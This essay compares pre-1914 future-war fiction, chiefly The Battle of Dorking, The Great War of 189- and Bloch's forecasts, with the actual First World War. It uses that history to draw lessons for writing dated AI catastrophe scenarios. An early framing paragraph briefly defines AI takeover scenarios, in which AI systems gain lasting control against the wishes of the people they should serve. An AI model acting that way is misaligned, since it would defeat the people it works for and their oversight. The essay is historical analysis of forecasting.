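# What Pre-1914 Future-War Fiction Teaches about Writing AI Catastrophe Scenarios

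## Future-war stories and the war of 1914 to 1918

Future-war fiction is a genre of stories about a great war yet to come, most of them written in the four decades before 1914. Writers usually set the war a few years ahead, named or barely disguised the enemy, and told the story as though it were already history. The best-known kind is the invasion story, in which a foreign army lands in the author's own country. In *Future-War Fiction*, the bibliographer I. F. Clarke (1997) traces the genre to 1644, when the Puritan Francis Cheynell wrote a six-page nightmare in which Charles I wins the English Civil War. Very few such stories appeared over the next two centuries. In 1871 George Chesney, a British army engineer, published *The Battle of Dorking*, about a successful German invasion of England, and from then until the First World War new stories appeared every year in Britain, France or Germany.

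Since 2021, forecasters and researchers have published similar stories about artificial intelligence. These are dated, step-by-step accounts of how the coming years might go, written more to inform or persuade than to entertain. In a takeover scenario, AI systems gain lasting control against the wishes of the people whose interests they should serve. A transition scenario describes how society gets from today's AI to systems far more capable than people, and it may end well or badly. These stories are hard to judge while most of the years they describe still lie ahead, but the future-war stories can be compared with the war that followed. They too dealt with technology that nobody had yet used at full scale, experts wrote many of them for general readers, and a good number supported a particular policy. The comparison is loose, since writers before 1914 could study recent wars and nobody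 can study a past AI takeover.

### Who wrote the stories and how they sold

Serving and retired officers dominated the genre in its early years. The most productive was Émile Driant, a French infantry officer who published about a dozen future-war stories as "Capitaine Danrit", seven of which fill more than 7,500 pages. He died on the Verdun front in 1916. Clarke argues that these officers wrote fiction because they wanted money for troops and warships, and Chesney had shown that a story could reach the voters who would have to pay, which pamphlets could not do as well. Politicians used fiction in the same way. Hugh Arnold-Forster, a British Member of Parliament, wrote *In a Conning Tower* (1888) to show the public what a fight between two ironclad warships would be like. It had eight pamphlet editions and was translated into four other languages.

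Journalists and professional novelists also began writing these stories in the 1890s and soon had most of the market. In *They got it all wrong!* (2023), a study of the British stories as military history, Jorit Wintjes finds that about two-thirds of the texts carried the author's real name. The rest were split fairly evenly between anonymous works and works under pseudonyms such as "Searchlight", probably the service nickname of the naval officer Sydney Eardley-Wilmot.

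The change of authors followed a change in the press. Chesney's story came out in *Blackwood's Magazine*, a respectable monthly with prosperous, Conservative readers. By the mid-1890s nearly everyone in Britain could read, and the owners of new cheap weeklies and newspapers were looking for serials. Alfred Harmsworth, later Lord Northcliffe, hired the sensational novelist William Le Queux to write one for his weekly *Answers*. It ran for about six months, and the book version, *The Great War in England in 1897* (1894), went through five editions in a month. Louis Tracy wrote *The Final War* (1896) for *Pearson's Weekly*, partly making up the plot as the instalments came due. Thomas Graf (2020), in *Identity and Empire in British Future-War Fiction, 1871-1914*, observes that the fictional battles became more exciting in these years and often less accurate. Sales figures are mostly lost, but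 Wintjes guesses that they ranged from a few hundred copies for a small pamphlet to hundreds of thousands for a serial in a big paper.

Historians disagree about how seriously readers took these stories. Clarke reads most of them as arguments for a bigger army or more ships, and estimates that about two-thirds kept close to political and military facts. Christian Melby (2019), in *Empire and Nation in British Future-War and Invasion-Scare Fiction, 1871–1914*, thinks historians have overstated readers' fear and understated their enjoyment of a spectacle that put their own towns and their own kind of people into the fighting. Some of his better evidence comes from the British stories of 1896, in which the country fought the United States; fought the United States and France together; joined Austria against Russia and Turkey; and joined the United States against France and Germany. Four authors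 sincerely predicting the next war would be unlikely to disagree so much. At least some of them were looking for a fresh plot, so the enemy in a story is weak evidence of what its author expected.

### How many there were

Clarke's 1966 checklist has 321 texts up to 1914. He enlarged it in 1992 for the second edition of *Voices Prophesying War*, and Graf, working from that version, counts more than 400 titles for 1871 to 1914, over 200 of them in English from the British Isles. Wintjes calls the 1966 checklist the most recent available and names two British stories that it misses. Clarke himself estimated in 1997 that there were at least about 400 texts in English, French and German. The difference between 321 and 400 is therefore largely due to which edition a scholar used.

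Other totals differ because the compilers were counting different things. An essay on Russia's place in the genre, *Have academic studies of Victorian and Edwardian invasion literature significantly under represented* (2020), reports that Cecil Eby examined sixty works for a 1988 book and found Germany as the enemy 41 times, France 18 times and Russia 8 times. The sum is more than sixty, so some stories had several enemies. *Invasion Novels*, part of the Victorian fiction database At the Circulating Library, includes only novels about an invasion of England, and none after 1901. The *Timeline of Featured Stories*, on a website about the genre, is broader and includes parodies, colonial pamphlets and more than a dozen replies to Chesney from 1871 alone.

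The borders of the genre are also uncertain. Graf's definition requires a future military conflict between the British Empire and a foreign power, so it includes sea stories in which no enemy lands and excludes *Dracula*, which some critics treat as a tale of invasion. Spy novels in which the hero foils the plan before any ship sails could be counted or left out. A claim like "most of the stories foresaw a short war" therefore depends on whose list one uses, and nobody has graded all 400 stories. The ones people still discuss are the famous ones, which are a poor sample of the genre as a whole.

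### Political war fiction and its three types

Wintjes separates what he calls political war fiction from science fiction. A political war story grew out of a particular military or political dispute, and its author wanted to sway opinion on it. After a company began work towards a Channel Tunnel in 1881, several stories appeared in 1882 in which the French seize the tunnel. Naval stories multiplied in the years before Parliament passed the Naval Defence Act of 1889. This purpose is often clear from the prefaces. Lord Roberts, the last Commander-in-Chief of the British Army, for example, endorsed Le Queux's books.

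Wintjes separates political future-war stories from science fiction by whether the war depends on futuristic machines. Russian airships appear in two British stories of the 1890s, but he counts both as political because the war would run much the same without them. The war in H. G. Wells's *The War in the Air* (1908) depends on its aircraft, so Wintjes classes it as science fiction. Tracy's *The Final War*, which has an "electric rifle" and a battery pack worn on the soldier's back, falls somewhere between. The distinction is least convincing for Wells, who also had political aims, although he was not promoting a bill before Parliament. As a critic in the magazine Strange Horizons points out, he used the conventions of the invasion story to attack militarism and empire.

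Wintjes finds three main types of political war fiction. The first covers a whole war. These stories are usually long, and many explain the politics behind the fighting. Le Queux's 1894 book is close to this type, though it contains little diplomacy. The second type describes a single battle or invasion and hardly mentions what came before or after. Examples are *The Battle of Dorking* and Horace Lester's *The Taking of Dover* (1888), which is written as a letter from the French governor of the captured town to his son. The third type is about a single weapon. In George Griffith's "The Raid of Le Vengeur" (1901), a French submarine attacks British ships off the south coast of England and a destroyer hunts it down. Many stories mix the types.

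A story meant to change votes had to be believable, and Wintjes concludes that political war fiction is good evidence of what contemporaries thought a war would be like. The need to be believable led authors to take their material from the last war in the newspapers, so a Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that followed France's defeat in 1871, kept reappearing in wars set decades later. A writer who needs to be believed also has a reason to leave out whatever readers would find incredible, which would have included some of what happened after 1914.

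### Forecasts, warnings and how to grade them

Future-war writing before 1914 included both forecasts and warning stories. A forecast states what its author thinks will happen, and later events can confirm or refute it. A warning story describes events its author hopes readers will act to prevent. Graf contrasts *The Great War of 189-*, in which military and political experts described what they thought would "probably occur in the immediate future", with cautionary tales like Chesney's.

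Warnings are harder to grade than forecasts. Suppose an author predicts an invasion unless the government enlarges the fleet, the government enlarges it, and nobody invades. The outcome would be the same whether the story was wrong from the start or helped prevent an invasion. The author's claim was about what would happen if the fleet stayed small, so events never tested it. To give the story credit, one would have to show that readers acted because of it and that their action kept the enemy away. A. Michael Matin, a literary scholar who has studied the officers who wrote such stories, concedes in a passage that Melby quotes that the effect of the fiction on policy remains "largely in the realm of speculation".

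A warning can be sound even if the event it describes is unlikely. If an invasion had a one in ten chance of happening and would have been ruinous, it was worth warning about, even though it would probably not have happened.

A warning story can still fail as a prediction, because events can test it if the public ignored the measure it called for. Some stories, for instance, foretold an invasion of Britain unless the country trained all its young men. Britain had no conscription until 1916, and no army landed. (The writers could reply that the navy had grown in the meantime.) Much of a story does not depend on the warning, such as who sides with whom, how long the armies fight, and what happens to the food supply. No reform in London would have changed what a machine gun does to men crossing an open field. Such details can be checked against events like any other forecast. Clarke and Wintjes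 disagree about them. Clarke holds that the authors missed the war that came, while Wintjes holds that they were often close.

### The war that came

The German civilian deaths under the blockade are the least certain figures in the table, but historians also disagree about the military deaths. Antoine Prost's *War Losses* (2014) puts the military dead at 10,057,600, against earlier totals of 9.2 to 9.5 million. Armies kept their records mainly to learn how many men could still fight, and the "missing" included the dead, prisoners and men in distant hospitals. Commanders also had reasons to play losses down. Prost includes soldiers who died of illness and in prison camps, but leaves out more than 38,000 Americans who died of illness without leaving the United States. For the submarine war, the table follows Mark Karau's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare* (2023).

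| Feature | What happened |
|---|---|
| Trigger and alliances | Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, a month after the murder of its heir to the throne; within three weeks Russia, France and Britain were at war with Germany and Austria-Hungary |
| Length | Four years and three and a half months, to the armistice of 11 November 1918 |
| Trench deadlock | No offensive broke open the Western Front between the end of 1914 and March 1918; about 20,000 British soldiers died on the first day of the Somme |
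| Military deaths | About 10 million, by Prost's count |
| Submarines | German submarines sank 6,394 ships, 11.9 million tons in all, according to Karau |
| Aircraft | German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain; at the front, aircraft mainly scouted and directed artillery |
| Tanks | Britain first used them in September 1916, with 49 available, and massed 476 at Cambrai in November 1917 |
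| Blockade and food | Britain blockaded Germany from a distance; estimates of the German civilian deaths that followed run from about 424,000 to 763,000 |
| Economic mobilisation | France called up 8 million men; Britain brought in conscription in 1916 and ran more than 200 state munitions factories |
| Fallen empires | Four: the Russian in 1917, the German and Austro-Hungarian in 1918, the Ottoman in 1922 |
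| Invasion of Britain | None; German warships shelled coastal towns, and killed more than 100 people in one raid in December 1914 |

Hindsight is most likely to mislead on the second row. David Morgan-Owen argues in 1914-1918-Online's *Imagined War* (2025) that the general staffs of 1914 knew a long war was possible and perhaps likely, and planned fast offensives in the hope of avoiding one. On his account, the long-held view that they all expected a quick victory, which would make a short war in a novel a forgivable mistake, is a myth. German planners spared the Netherlands partly so that goods could still reach Germany through it in a long war. In August 1914 the British Admiralty was preparing orders for warships that could not enter service before mid-1915. Newspaper readers had some warning too, since many people had seen photographs of British dead from the Boer War. An author who left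 out what informed people already suspected deserves a lower mark than one who missed what almost nobody foresaw.

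## The Battle of Dorking, 1871

George Chesney came home from India in 1870 to set up a college for engineers who would work there. He had fought at the siege of Delhi in 1857 and later run public works, but had never written fiction. Blackwood's Magazine published his story *The Battle of Dorking* anonymously at the front of its May 1871 issue, while the German armies that had defeated France were still in the country.

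The narrator is an old man talking to his grandchildren, who are about to emigrate. Fifty years earlier he was a government clerk and a part-time volunteer soldier. Britain was rich and sure of itself. Then a rising in India took away part of the small army, a quarrel with the United States sent ten thousand men to Canada, and nearly half of the regulars left at home were in Ireland, waiting for an invasion by Irish republicans. The navy was scattered from the West Indies to the China seas, and a decoy had drawn its best ships to the Dardanelles. At that moment an unnamed power, whose soldiers speak German, annexed Holland and Denmark. The British government, pushed on by the press, declared war.

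The Admiralty needs ten days to gather what ships it can. The fleet sails on 10 August, laying a telegraph cable behind it so Londoners can follow the battle in special editions. The enemy avoids a close fight and leaves "fatal engines" in the water, which sink every British ironclad but one within minutes. (The telegrams use the word "torpedoes", which then also meant mines.) On Sunday 15 August the enemy lands in force near Worthing, on the south coast.

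The defenders have plenty of men and a strong position on the chalk hills above Dorking, but they lack supplies and equipment. A food train reaches them, but they have no carts to unload it into and no pots to cook the meat in. Some of the recruits get old muskets for which the country has no ammunition. On the Tuesday the volunteers hold a bank beside a lane until the enemy comes round their left flank. Their own reserves fire on them by mistake, and the army falls apart. Next morning 180 of the nearly 500 men in the narrator's regiment answer the roll. The enemy captures Woolwich, the only arsenal, and the war is lost. Canada and the West Indies go to the United States, Gibraltar and Malta go to the victor, and Australia, India and Ireland break away. Half a century later the British are still paying taxes to cover the ransom.

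The story's horizon, the time between its publication and the events it describes, is short but hard to pin down. The Dorking Museum, in a note on The Riddle of the Sands' page *The Battle of Dorking*, puts the fighting in 1875, the year that fits the weekdays in the text. In other passages, however, the defeat of France is only months old.

### The demand came before the plot

On 8 February 1871, during a national debate over army reform, Chesney wrote to the publisher John Blackwood that a tale might bring home "the necessity for a thorough reorganisation". Clarke (1997) prints the letter in *Before and After The Battle of Dorking*. In it, Chesney had already settled on the ending, with a successful invasion and "the collapse of our power and commerce in consequence". So he began with a policy demand and then looked for events that would make readers want it. A story written this way can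 still reflect a real danger, but the method doesn't require the author to ask how likely the events are.

Chesney's demand is less clear than it first seems. Clarke takes it to be conscription, and near the end the narrator complains that politicians refused the "enforced arming" of the nation's men. But the narrator says earlier that the army cost quite enough and that Britain fell short in organisation and forethought. *The Impact of Fiction on Public Debate in Late Victorian Britain* (Kirkwood, 2012) follows the historian Howard Bailes in placing Chesney among the officers who wanted a small, highly professional army that would not try to match the continental ones.

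Earlier writers had also described invasions in order to improve the defences. In 1850 Sir Francis Head wrote about a French march on London in a 410-page book that only specialists could follow, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Battle of Dorking* lists a privately published invasion story by Alfred Bate Richards from 1870, which had no effect. Chesney took his method from Émile Erckmann and Alexandre Chatrian, two Frenchmen who wrote novels together about ordinary soldiers under Napoleon. As in their books, the narrator is an old man recalling his service in the ranks. He can explain causes with hindsight, but as a young private he saw almost nothing of the battle except smoke, rain and the men beside him.

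The narrator's limited view also makes the weakest part of the plot, the loss of the fleet, harder to question. It is the least likely event in the story and everything afterwards depends on it, but the narrator learns of it only from a few scraps of telegram before the cable goes dead. The story spends about a paragraph on how the strongest navy in the world was lost, compared with several pages on the search for kettles and bread, which any old soldier would recognise.

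### The absent fleet and the secret weapon

Chesney wanted to show that the army was unfit, but the army would matter only if the navy lost control of the Channel. So in his story most of the fleet is abroad and a new weapon sinks the rest. Clarke calls the fleet's absence a fictional device and thinks it gave critics a way to attack the story.

William Vernon Harcourt, a Liberal Member of Parliament, was the critic who used it most. In letters to The Times from January 1872 he declared an invasion "impossible" and mocked the decoyed fleet as the favourite theory of "panic-mongers". A correspondent who signed himself "J.S.L." replied that a British fleet had been decoyed before. In 1805 the French admiral Villeneuve drew Nelson across the Atlantic, which J.S.L. said left the French masters of the Channel for nearly three weeks. This was a poor example, since Nelson commanded the Mediterranean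 fleet and another British fleet was watching the main French base at Brest the whole time.

Simple arithmetic supports Harcourt's complaint. If a rising in India, a crisis with America, an alarm in Ireland and a decoy to the Dardanelles each had a one-in-five chance of happening in a given year, independently of the others, all four would fall in the same year about once in six centuries. Chesney's defenders could answer that the four are connected, because an enemy would wait for a bad year or help to make one, and the narrator does believe that the enemy engineered the war. That reply is fair for the Dardanelles but weaker for India.

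The "fatal engines" were less fanciful. In 1877 Lord Charles Beresford, a naval officer and MP, thought such a blow to the fleet was possible, though not very probable. But Chesney gave the invention to only one side. Mines that can sink ironclads can also sink crowded troopships, and a defender can lay them off his own beaches in advance. Railways and the telegraph should also have helped the British, who could move troops to the coast faster than an enemy could land them, but in the story they mostly cause confusion. Chesney gives Britain no countermeasure to the new weapon, although his narrator mentions that the government had been warned about it.

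Officers argued over all this at the Royal United Service Institution, a society for discussing military questions. Kirkwood follows the quarrel, drawing on Matin's (2011) study of how Chesney's professional peers reacted to the story. On 15 May 1872 Harcourt lectured at the Institution on the dangers of invasion. To show how much shipping an army needs, he said that the British had used 400 transports and the French 280 in the Crimean landing of 1854. Captain Robert Horne of the Royal Engineers then wrote to The Times with the official figures, which were less than a quarter of Harcourt's.

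Harcourt also accused Chesney of assuming what he had to prove. Chesney's elder brother Charles, who had taught military history at the Staff College, replied that Harcourt was doing the same. He wrote that Harcourt's case assumed a fleet that was manned, all together and always in the right place, with the whole army on the spot in case an invader slipped past.

Kirkwood judges that Harcourt lost the argument, and Harcourt did adopt figures close to Charles Chesney's and withdraw in June. He had been careless with numbers, and "impossible" was too strong a word. But no one invaded Britain in the next forty-odd years, so on the main point he was closer to the truth than the officers who corrected him.

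### How readers took it

Blackwood repeatedly reprinted the May issue, then sold the story as a sixpenny pamphlet. In a letter that Clarke dates to 15 July 1871, Blackwood put sales at "materially over 80 000". Kirkwood gives 80,000 for June alone and another 30,000 for July, which agrees with the total of more than 100,000 that Wintjes cites. Within months the story appeared in Dutch, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, and was reprinted in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The French publisher named the Prussians in the subtitle, and an edition in Rio de Janeiro credited the story to Benjamin Disraeli, the leader of the opposition. The editor of the German magazine Die Grenzboten, which printed a translation, thought Chesney was quite wrong to portray Germany as eager for war and territory, but that he told some truths about Britain.

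The Times replied at once, complaining of a "new panic" in a leading article on 8 May. On 22 June it printed its own story, "The Second Armada", commissioned from the journalist Abraham Hayward. The leader-writer who introduced it argued that "one imaginary history is, as far as argument goes, as good as another". About twenty counter-stories and a music-hall song followed. The stories usually ended more happily, as in John Charles Stone's *What Happened After the Battle of Dorking; Or, the Victory of Tunbridge Wells*. James Payn wrote *The Cruise of the Anti-Torpedo*, and a writer calling himself Motly Ranke McCauley wrote about an invasion of Germany instead.

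The leader-writer was right that an invented defeat proves nothing, and the same is true of an invented victory. Stone's title suggests the trouble with this kind of debate, since a reply that starts after Dorking doesn't address how the Germans got there. Harcourt and the officers who wrote to The Times made more progress because they checked individual steps in the plot, such as the number of transports or the location of the fleet, against evidence.

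Gladstone, the Prime Minister, attacked the story in a speech to the Working Men's Liberal Association at Whitby on 2 September. He said such follies made the British ridiculous abroad and cost taxpayers ever larger sums. "Be on your guard against alarmism," he told his audience. The Spectator of 4 November reported another speech in which he said he had little more charity for people who spread panics than for those who spread smallpox or cattle-plague.

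By then few people were still buying the pamphlet. Sales were falling fast by the end of September, and Blackwood sent Chesney his last cheque in April 1872. According to Clarke, the British had begun to forget the alarm by that time. The argument among officers and politicians lasted longer. Harcourt gave his lecture in May 1872, and Members of Parliament were still citing the story in 1877.

### What Chesney foresaw

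The story's main event, an invasion of Britain, did not happen in the war of 1914 to 1918. Chesney's remedy was not the reason, because Britain had not adopted it. The navy kept invaders away, and in the years before the war the Admiralty had brought its best ships home to face Germany, the opposite of what he had imagined. In the story, Britain fights without allies, the war ends in about three weeks, and the empire breaks up. The real war lasted more than four years, Britain had France and Russia as allies in 1914, and the empire outlasted the war.

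Chesney's choice of Germany as the invader was partly prophetic, because he saw at once that the power which had beaten France could become a danger to Britain. But Clarke points out that relations between Britain and Germany were good in 1871 and stayed good until Germany began to build a great fleet in 1898. With France beaten, no one could imagine any other country invading Britain. Germany had almost no navy, so Chesney had to give it Dutch and Danish ports and the ships of an unnamed ally.

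Chesney was at his best on what it takes to make an army. His volunteers are brave, numerous and nearly useless, because their officers do not know their work and nobody has planned how to feed them. The narrator says that one might as well learn rifle drill with a broomstick as with the old muskets, and in 1914 many of Britain's new recruits did drill with dummy rifles. In the story, shipyard workers escape the militia ballot and wages of ten shillings a day draw men away from the recruiting office. Armies and industry competed for skilled men during the real war too. Chesney also describes a company lying behind a four-foot bank under heavy shelling with hardly a man hit, although one flank attack undoes this advantage.

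Chesney was half right about trade. His narrator calls the Britain of his youth merely "a big workshop", dependent on other countries for its materials and much of its food. Chesney expected defeat to drive this trade elsewhere for good. In his story, the enemy does not sink merchant ships to starve the country into making peace, as German submarines tried to do in 1917. Chesney was also right on a smaller point, which the narrator mentions in passing: the United States has become a great power since his youth.

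### What it changed

Kirkwood claims the most influence for the story. He attributes the army's manoeuvres of September 1871, which involved almost 33,000 men on and around the hills Chesney had written about, to the story's appearance in Blackwood's four months earlier. The closeness in time and place is striking, but it is his only evidence. The Prussian victories were reason enough for the British army to practise, and the attacking side was copying Prussian tactics. The Dorking Museum finds no immediate military response to the story.

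He also points to the thirteen forts completed by 1903 to protect London, three of which overlook Chesney's battlefield. He concedes that nobody can trace the forts directly to the story. A simpler explanation is that the chalk ridge is the obvious place to stop an army marching from the south coast to London, so a soldier choosing the site of a fictional battle and a soldier siting a fort would probably pick the same hills.

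Chesney's main demand appears not to have been met. An abstract of Clarke's 1965 article, in The Riddle of the Sands' *Essays & Journal Articles*, says that Chesney did not achieve his aim of strengthening the army. The military writer Spenser Wilkinson, an admirer, in effect admitted this in 1900 when he claimed that the story "would surely have brought about the reform it was written to promote" had prosperity not numbed the country.

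Later admirers made less careful claims about the story's influence. In 1915 the American publisher George Haven Putnam wrote that Chesney's story had created the Volunteer Force, and that the part-time soldiers then fighting in northern France were the direct result of the tale. But the Volunteer Force dates from 1859, twelve years before the story, whose full title is *The Battle of Dorking: Reminiscences of a Volunteer*. Putnam was introducing an invasion-of-America novel and wanted the United States to enlarge its armed forces, so he had a reason to credit Chesney's story with such an effect.

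Clarke suggests that if Britain had accepted conscription in 1871, a much larger expeditionary force "might well have prevented the outbreak of war in 1914". This is a stronger argument, because a big British army ready to cross the Channel would have made a quick German victory in France look harder. But France and Russia both had mass conscript armies in 1914, and these did not deter Germany. German leaders were also unsure until late in the crisis whether Britain would fight, and conscription would not have removed that doubt. Chesney did not ask for such an army either. The troops in his story are there to defend England, and Kirkwood finds that even later in his career Chesney would not have approved of plans to send British soldiers to fight on the European mainland.

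Chesney's career did not suffer. He rose to general, entered Parliament as a Conservative, and gave his name to a gold medal that the Royal United Service Institution still awards. He was not a habitual alarmist. In 1878 many of his colleagues feared a Russian attack on India, and he dismissed that fear as "alarmist".

Chesney clearly influenced other writers. In 1885 the French translator Augustin Garçon paid tribute to him and wrote that the British seemed to be the masters of the "imaginary battle", a kind of story meant to push governments into better defences. A London publisher reissued Chesney's story in September 1914, with a preface on its lessons for the new war. In the 1940s Hitler's army received a German edition titled *Was England erwartet* ("What England expects").

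## Two forecasts of the 1890s, a story by experts and a study by Ivan Bloch

In the 1890s two works seriously tried to describe the next war between the great powers. *The Great War of 189—*, by Colomb, Maurice and colleagues, told it as a series of newspaper telegrams. They were a rear-admiral, two army officers and four journalists, and their title page called the story a forecast. Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, left finance and spent eight years collecting figures on weapons, food, prices and public debt, then published six volumes in Russian in 1898. Both works dealt with the same armies and the same new rifles, but they were wrong about almost opposite things.

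### How the story starts its war

The story ran as a serial in Black and White, an illustrated weekly, and came out as a book in December 1892. It opens on Sunday 3 April with a telegram from Constantinople. Assassins have wounded Prince Ferdinand of Bulgaria at Samakoff, a mining town south of Sofia. One man's pistol misfired, a second man stabbed the prince, and both turn out to carry Russian passports. The prince begins to recover, but the quarrel spreads:

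- On 10 April Serbia attacks Bulgaria and does badly. That night Austria-Hungary seizes Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and calls this a precaution.
- On 19 April Russia lands at least 50,000 men at the Bulgarian port of Varna, as a guarantee against Austria.
- By 21 April the Russians, who have failed to get the Austrians out of Belgrade, are massing on the Austrian border. Germany mobilises seven of its twenty army corps, because a treaty of 1879 binds it to help Austria against a Russian attack.
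- On 30 April Russian guns fire on German cavalry near the frontier. Crowds in Paris demand war, and France soon declares it.

Italy then takes the field against France, and Russia declares war on Britain.

Four weeks pass between the stabbing and the first shots between Russians and Germans. In 1914 just under five weeks passed between the murder at Sarajevo and Germany's declaration of war on Russia. The victim in 1914 was also a Ferdinand by coincidence, but the authors had reasoned their way to the rest. In an invented leading article they argue that war will begin "on the Danube and not on the Rhine", then work out, treaty by treaty, how a Russian attack on Austria would bring in Germany, France and Italy. They add that the Tsar's hatred of war might not prevent one, because a ruler may be "too weak to restrain or deflect the set of the popular tide".

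For much of July 1914, German policymakers assumed that Austria-Hungary could punish Serbia without starting a wider war. Morgan-Owen, in 1914-1918-Online, thinks other outcomes would have been possible if the Austrians had moved faster. In the story's Belgrade episode they move overnight, and Russia reacts anyway. An invented episode can't settle whether moving faster would have changed the outcome, but its writers had at least considered what Russia would do next.

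The experts did much worse at predicting who would fight whom. In their story Britain is at war with Russia and France, which in effect puts it on Germany's side. One illustration shows a Turkish fort saluting British troopships as they pass through the Dardanelles. In March 1915 Turkish guns and mines sank British and French battleships in the same strait. The experts had based the two sides on the quarrels of 1892, when Britain's rivals were Russia in Asia and France in Egypt. That was sensible for a war expected at once, but Britain settled its differences with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907.

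The experts expected the war at once. Although the title gives the year only as "189–", details in the story point to 1892. Its 3 April is a Sunday, as it was that year, and a Paris workman paints the figures 92 on a monument to the lost provinces. The book reached the shops eight months after its war was due to begin.

### How the story fights it

The campaigns cover much of the world. The British land at Trebizond and fight the Russians in Bulgaria, Gurkhas help to take Vladivostok, and the French capture Sierra Leone. British troops reach India by way of the Canadian Pacific Railway. In the west the Germans march on Paris, the French save the city and win a great victory, and the two countries stop fighting. In September 1914 the French and British did turn back a German advance on Paris, at the Marne, but four years of trench warfare followed instead of a peace.

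The experts who wrote the story knew what the new weapons could do. On the eve of the campaign the German emperor tells his officers that smokeless powder and long-range magazine rifles have transformed war. A battle, he says, will break up into a hundred separate combats which no commander-in-chief can direct. Yet at the battle of Machault German horsemen charge French infantry who have formed squares, as infantry did at Waterloo, and later French cavalry charge the Prussian infantry. In Sofia the correspondent notices that many of the wounded are "bright and lively", and explains that this is because they were hit by the new small bullets.

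The story's leading article cites Count Moltke, the Prussian commander of 1870, for the view that wars between rulers have given way to wars between peoples. Moltke said this in a famous speech to the German parliament in May 1890, where he also warned that such a war might last seven years, or thirty. The story leaves out that warning, and its armies settle matters in quick campaigns. Wintjes likewise finds that the wars in this kind of fiction tended to last a year at most.

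The authors also had a policy to promote. The book ends with an interview with Sir Charles Dilke, a politician who wrote on defence, and a piece by Sir Charles Tupper, a Canadian statesman, on defending the Empire. Duncan Bell, a historian of political thought quoted on The Riddle of the Sands' page about the story, reads it as a case for stronger national and imperial defence. Britain's many distant campaigns support that case by showing every part of the Empire needing ships and troops at once. This aim may explain why so much of the fighting takes place in colonies and distant ports, but not why the war is short.

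### Birmingham and Stralsund

The popular serials of the decade described whole wars too, with larger armies and less diplomacy. In *The Great War in England in 1897* (1894), Le Queux sends French and Russian armies into Britain. At Birmingham, 150,000 Russians attack 50,000 British troops, and in a single day 42,000 Russians and 20,000 British are killed or wounded. The French shell central London from Greenwich, and warships bombard ports that refuse to pay a ransom. Wintjes counts the phrase "blown to atoms" seventeen times.

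In Tracy's *The Final War* (1896), Britain, later joined by the United States, fights France, Germany and Russia. At Stralsund, on the Baltic coast, more than 200,000 Germans attack a British and American bridgehead after a long bombardment. They advance through haze into machine-gun and rifle fire, and 15,000 fall in barely half an hour. The survivors have almost reached the trenches when a counterattack hits their flank. By evening the Germans have lost close to 50,000 men and gained nothing.

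Wintjes opens his article with this battle and doesn't say at first that it is fiction, because a modern reader will take it for the Somme. On 1 July 1916 the British army lost about 57,000 men killed, wounded and missing there, so Tracy's figure was a good estimate. The Birmingham losses are heavier in proportion, at 40 per cent of the defenders and 28 per cent of the attackers in one day. Wintjes thinks such numbers were considerable but believable at the time. At Le Mans in 1871 the French had lost nearly 25,000 killed and wounded, and perhaps 50,000 more had deserted.

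Tracy did not imagine the attacks continuing after such a slaughter, as the British attacks on the Somme did for four and a half months after the first of July. In *The Final War* the slaughter is one episode, and other events decide the war. Cavalry raiders capture the German emperor, who changes sides, and anarchists blow up the Tsar and his family in the Kremlin. Britain and America then bring peace to the world. Tracy told an interviewer in 1897 that he and a friend had thought of "a great war to be the end of all war".

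### Bloch's argument, step by step

Bloch, in *Is War Now Impossible?*, the English abridgement of 1899, builds each step on the one before.

Bloch starts with the rifle. A soldier could now fire about twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870. The old rifle threw its bullet in a high curve, so it endangered only the ground close to the target. The new bullet flew almost flat and would hit anything in its path for 660 yards. Narrower bullets were also lighter, so a Russian soldier who had carried 84 cartridges in 1877 now carried 170. Smokeless powder didn't give away the marksman's position or block his view of his targets.

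The field gun had improved even more. A shell that had burst into 19 to 30 pieces in 1870 now burst into 240. Bloch estimated what would happen to 10,000 men who advanced 2,200 yards in loose order against a fortified position. The defenders' guns would fire 1,450 rounds, scatter 275,000 bullets and fragments, and score 10,330 hits. He concluded that every man might be struck. But if the hits fell at random, some men would be struck several times and just over a third would not be struck at all. The attack would still fail, because it would lose nearly two-thirds of its men.

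Bloch expected soldiers who could not survive in the open to dig in. "The spade will be as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle," he told W. T. Stead, the English journalist who published the abridgement and interviewed him for its preface. He reckoned that a hundred men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action as they crossed the last 300 yards. *The Great War* (2016), an essay in the bulletin of the German Historical Institute London, likewise describes the spade as equal in importance to the gun in the fighting of 1914.

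Bloch expected the trenches to be separated by a belt about a thousand paces wide that nobody could cross. He predicted terrible slaughter at first, until commanders learned that they could not fight a battle to a decisive result. After that the armies would sit facing each other. Moltke had thought that nothing decisive would happen for at least two years, and Bloch agreed that the war would be long.

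A long war would then be a contest between economies. Bloch counted a little over ten million men under arms in Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy, France and Russia. Keeping them at eight shillings a day each would cost £4 million a day, or £1,460 million a year, while all the wars in Europe from Waterloo to 1878 had cost about £1,250 million. Governments would print money, and prices would soar. The armies would take the farm workers and fill the railways, and enemies would stop trading with each other. With its 1895 harvest and no imported wheat, Germany would have had no bread for 102 days of the year.

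The last step in Bloch's forecast is revolution. The industrial districts grew the least food and had the most socialists, so hunger would come first to the people most ready to revolt. The armies might not be able to keep order, because sharpshooters would have killed most of the officers, and an army without officers becomes a mob. Bloch thought hunger would end the war before any battle did, and might bring down the whole social order.

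### Where Bloch went wrong

Bloch's weakest inference was that the cost of war would lead to collapse. Stead objected in the interview that bankrupt states had won wars before. In 1876 Lord Derby, the British foreign secretary, had been sure that Russia could not afford to fight Turkey, but Russia went to war the next year. Bloch answered that such precedents did not apply to a society that ran on credit.

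Stead was right. The governments of 1914 borrowed from their own citizens, printed money and raised taxes. Bloch had thought that five powers together could not bear £4 million a day, but in the financial year 1917–18 Britain alone spent more than £7 million a day. The sums are not directly comparable, since prices had roughly doubled and the British figure includes shells and loans to allies. Bloch had good reason to think a long war would ruin the states that fought it, but a state can put off its ruin until after the war by borrowing. Germany's currency collapsed in 1923, five years after the armistice.

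He also expected generals to learn quickly, saying that one or two disasters would cure them of any wish to come to close quarters. Instead, they kept attacking for four years, and by 1918 they had found ways across the deadly belt, using better artillery methods, tanks and small groups of infantry. Bloch had assumed that rifles would keep getting deadlier, but he hadn't allowed for any countermeasure to them. He also thought no one could direct and feed armies of millions. In August 1914, Germany sent about 3 million men and 850,000 horses west in a few days, according to the German Historical Institute's essay.

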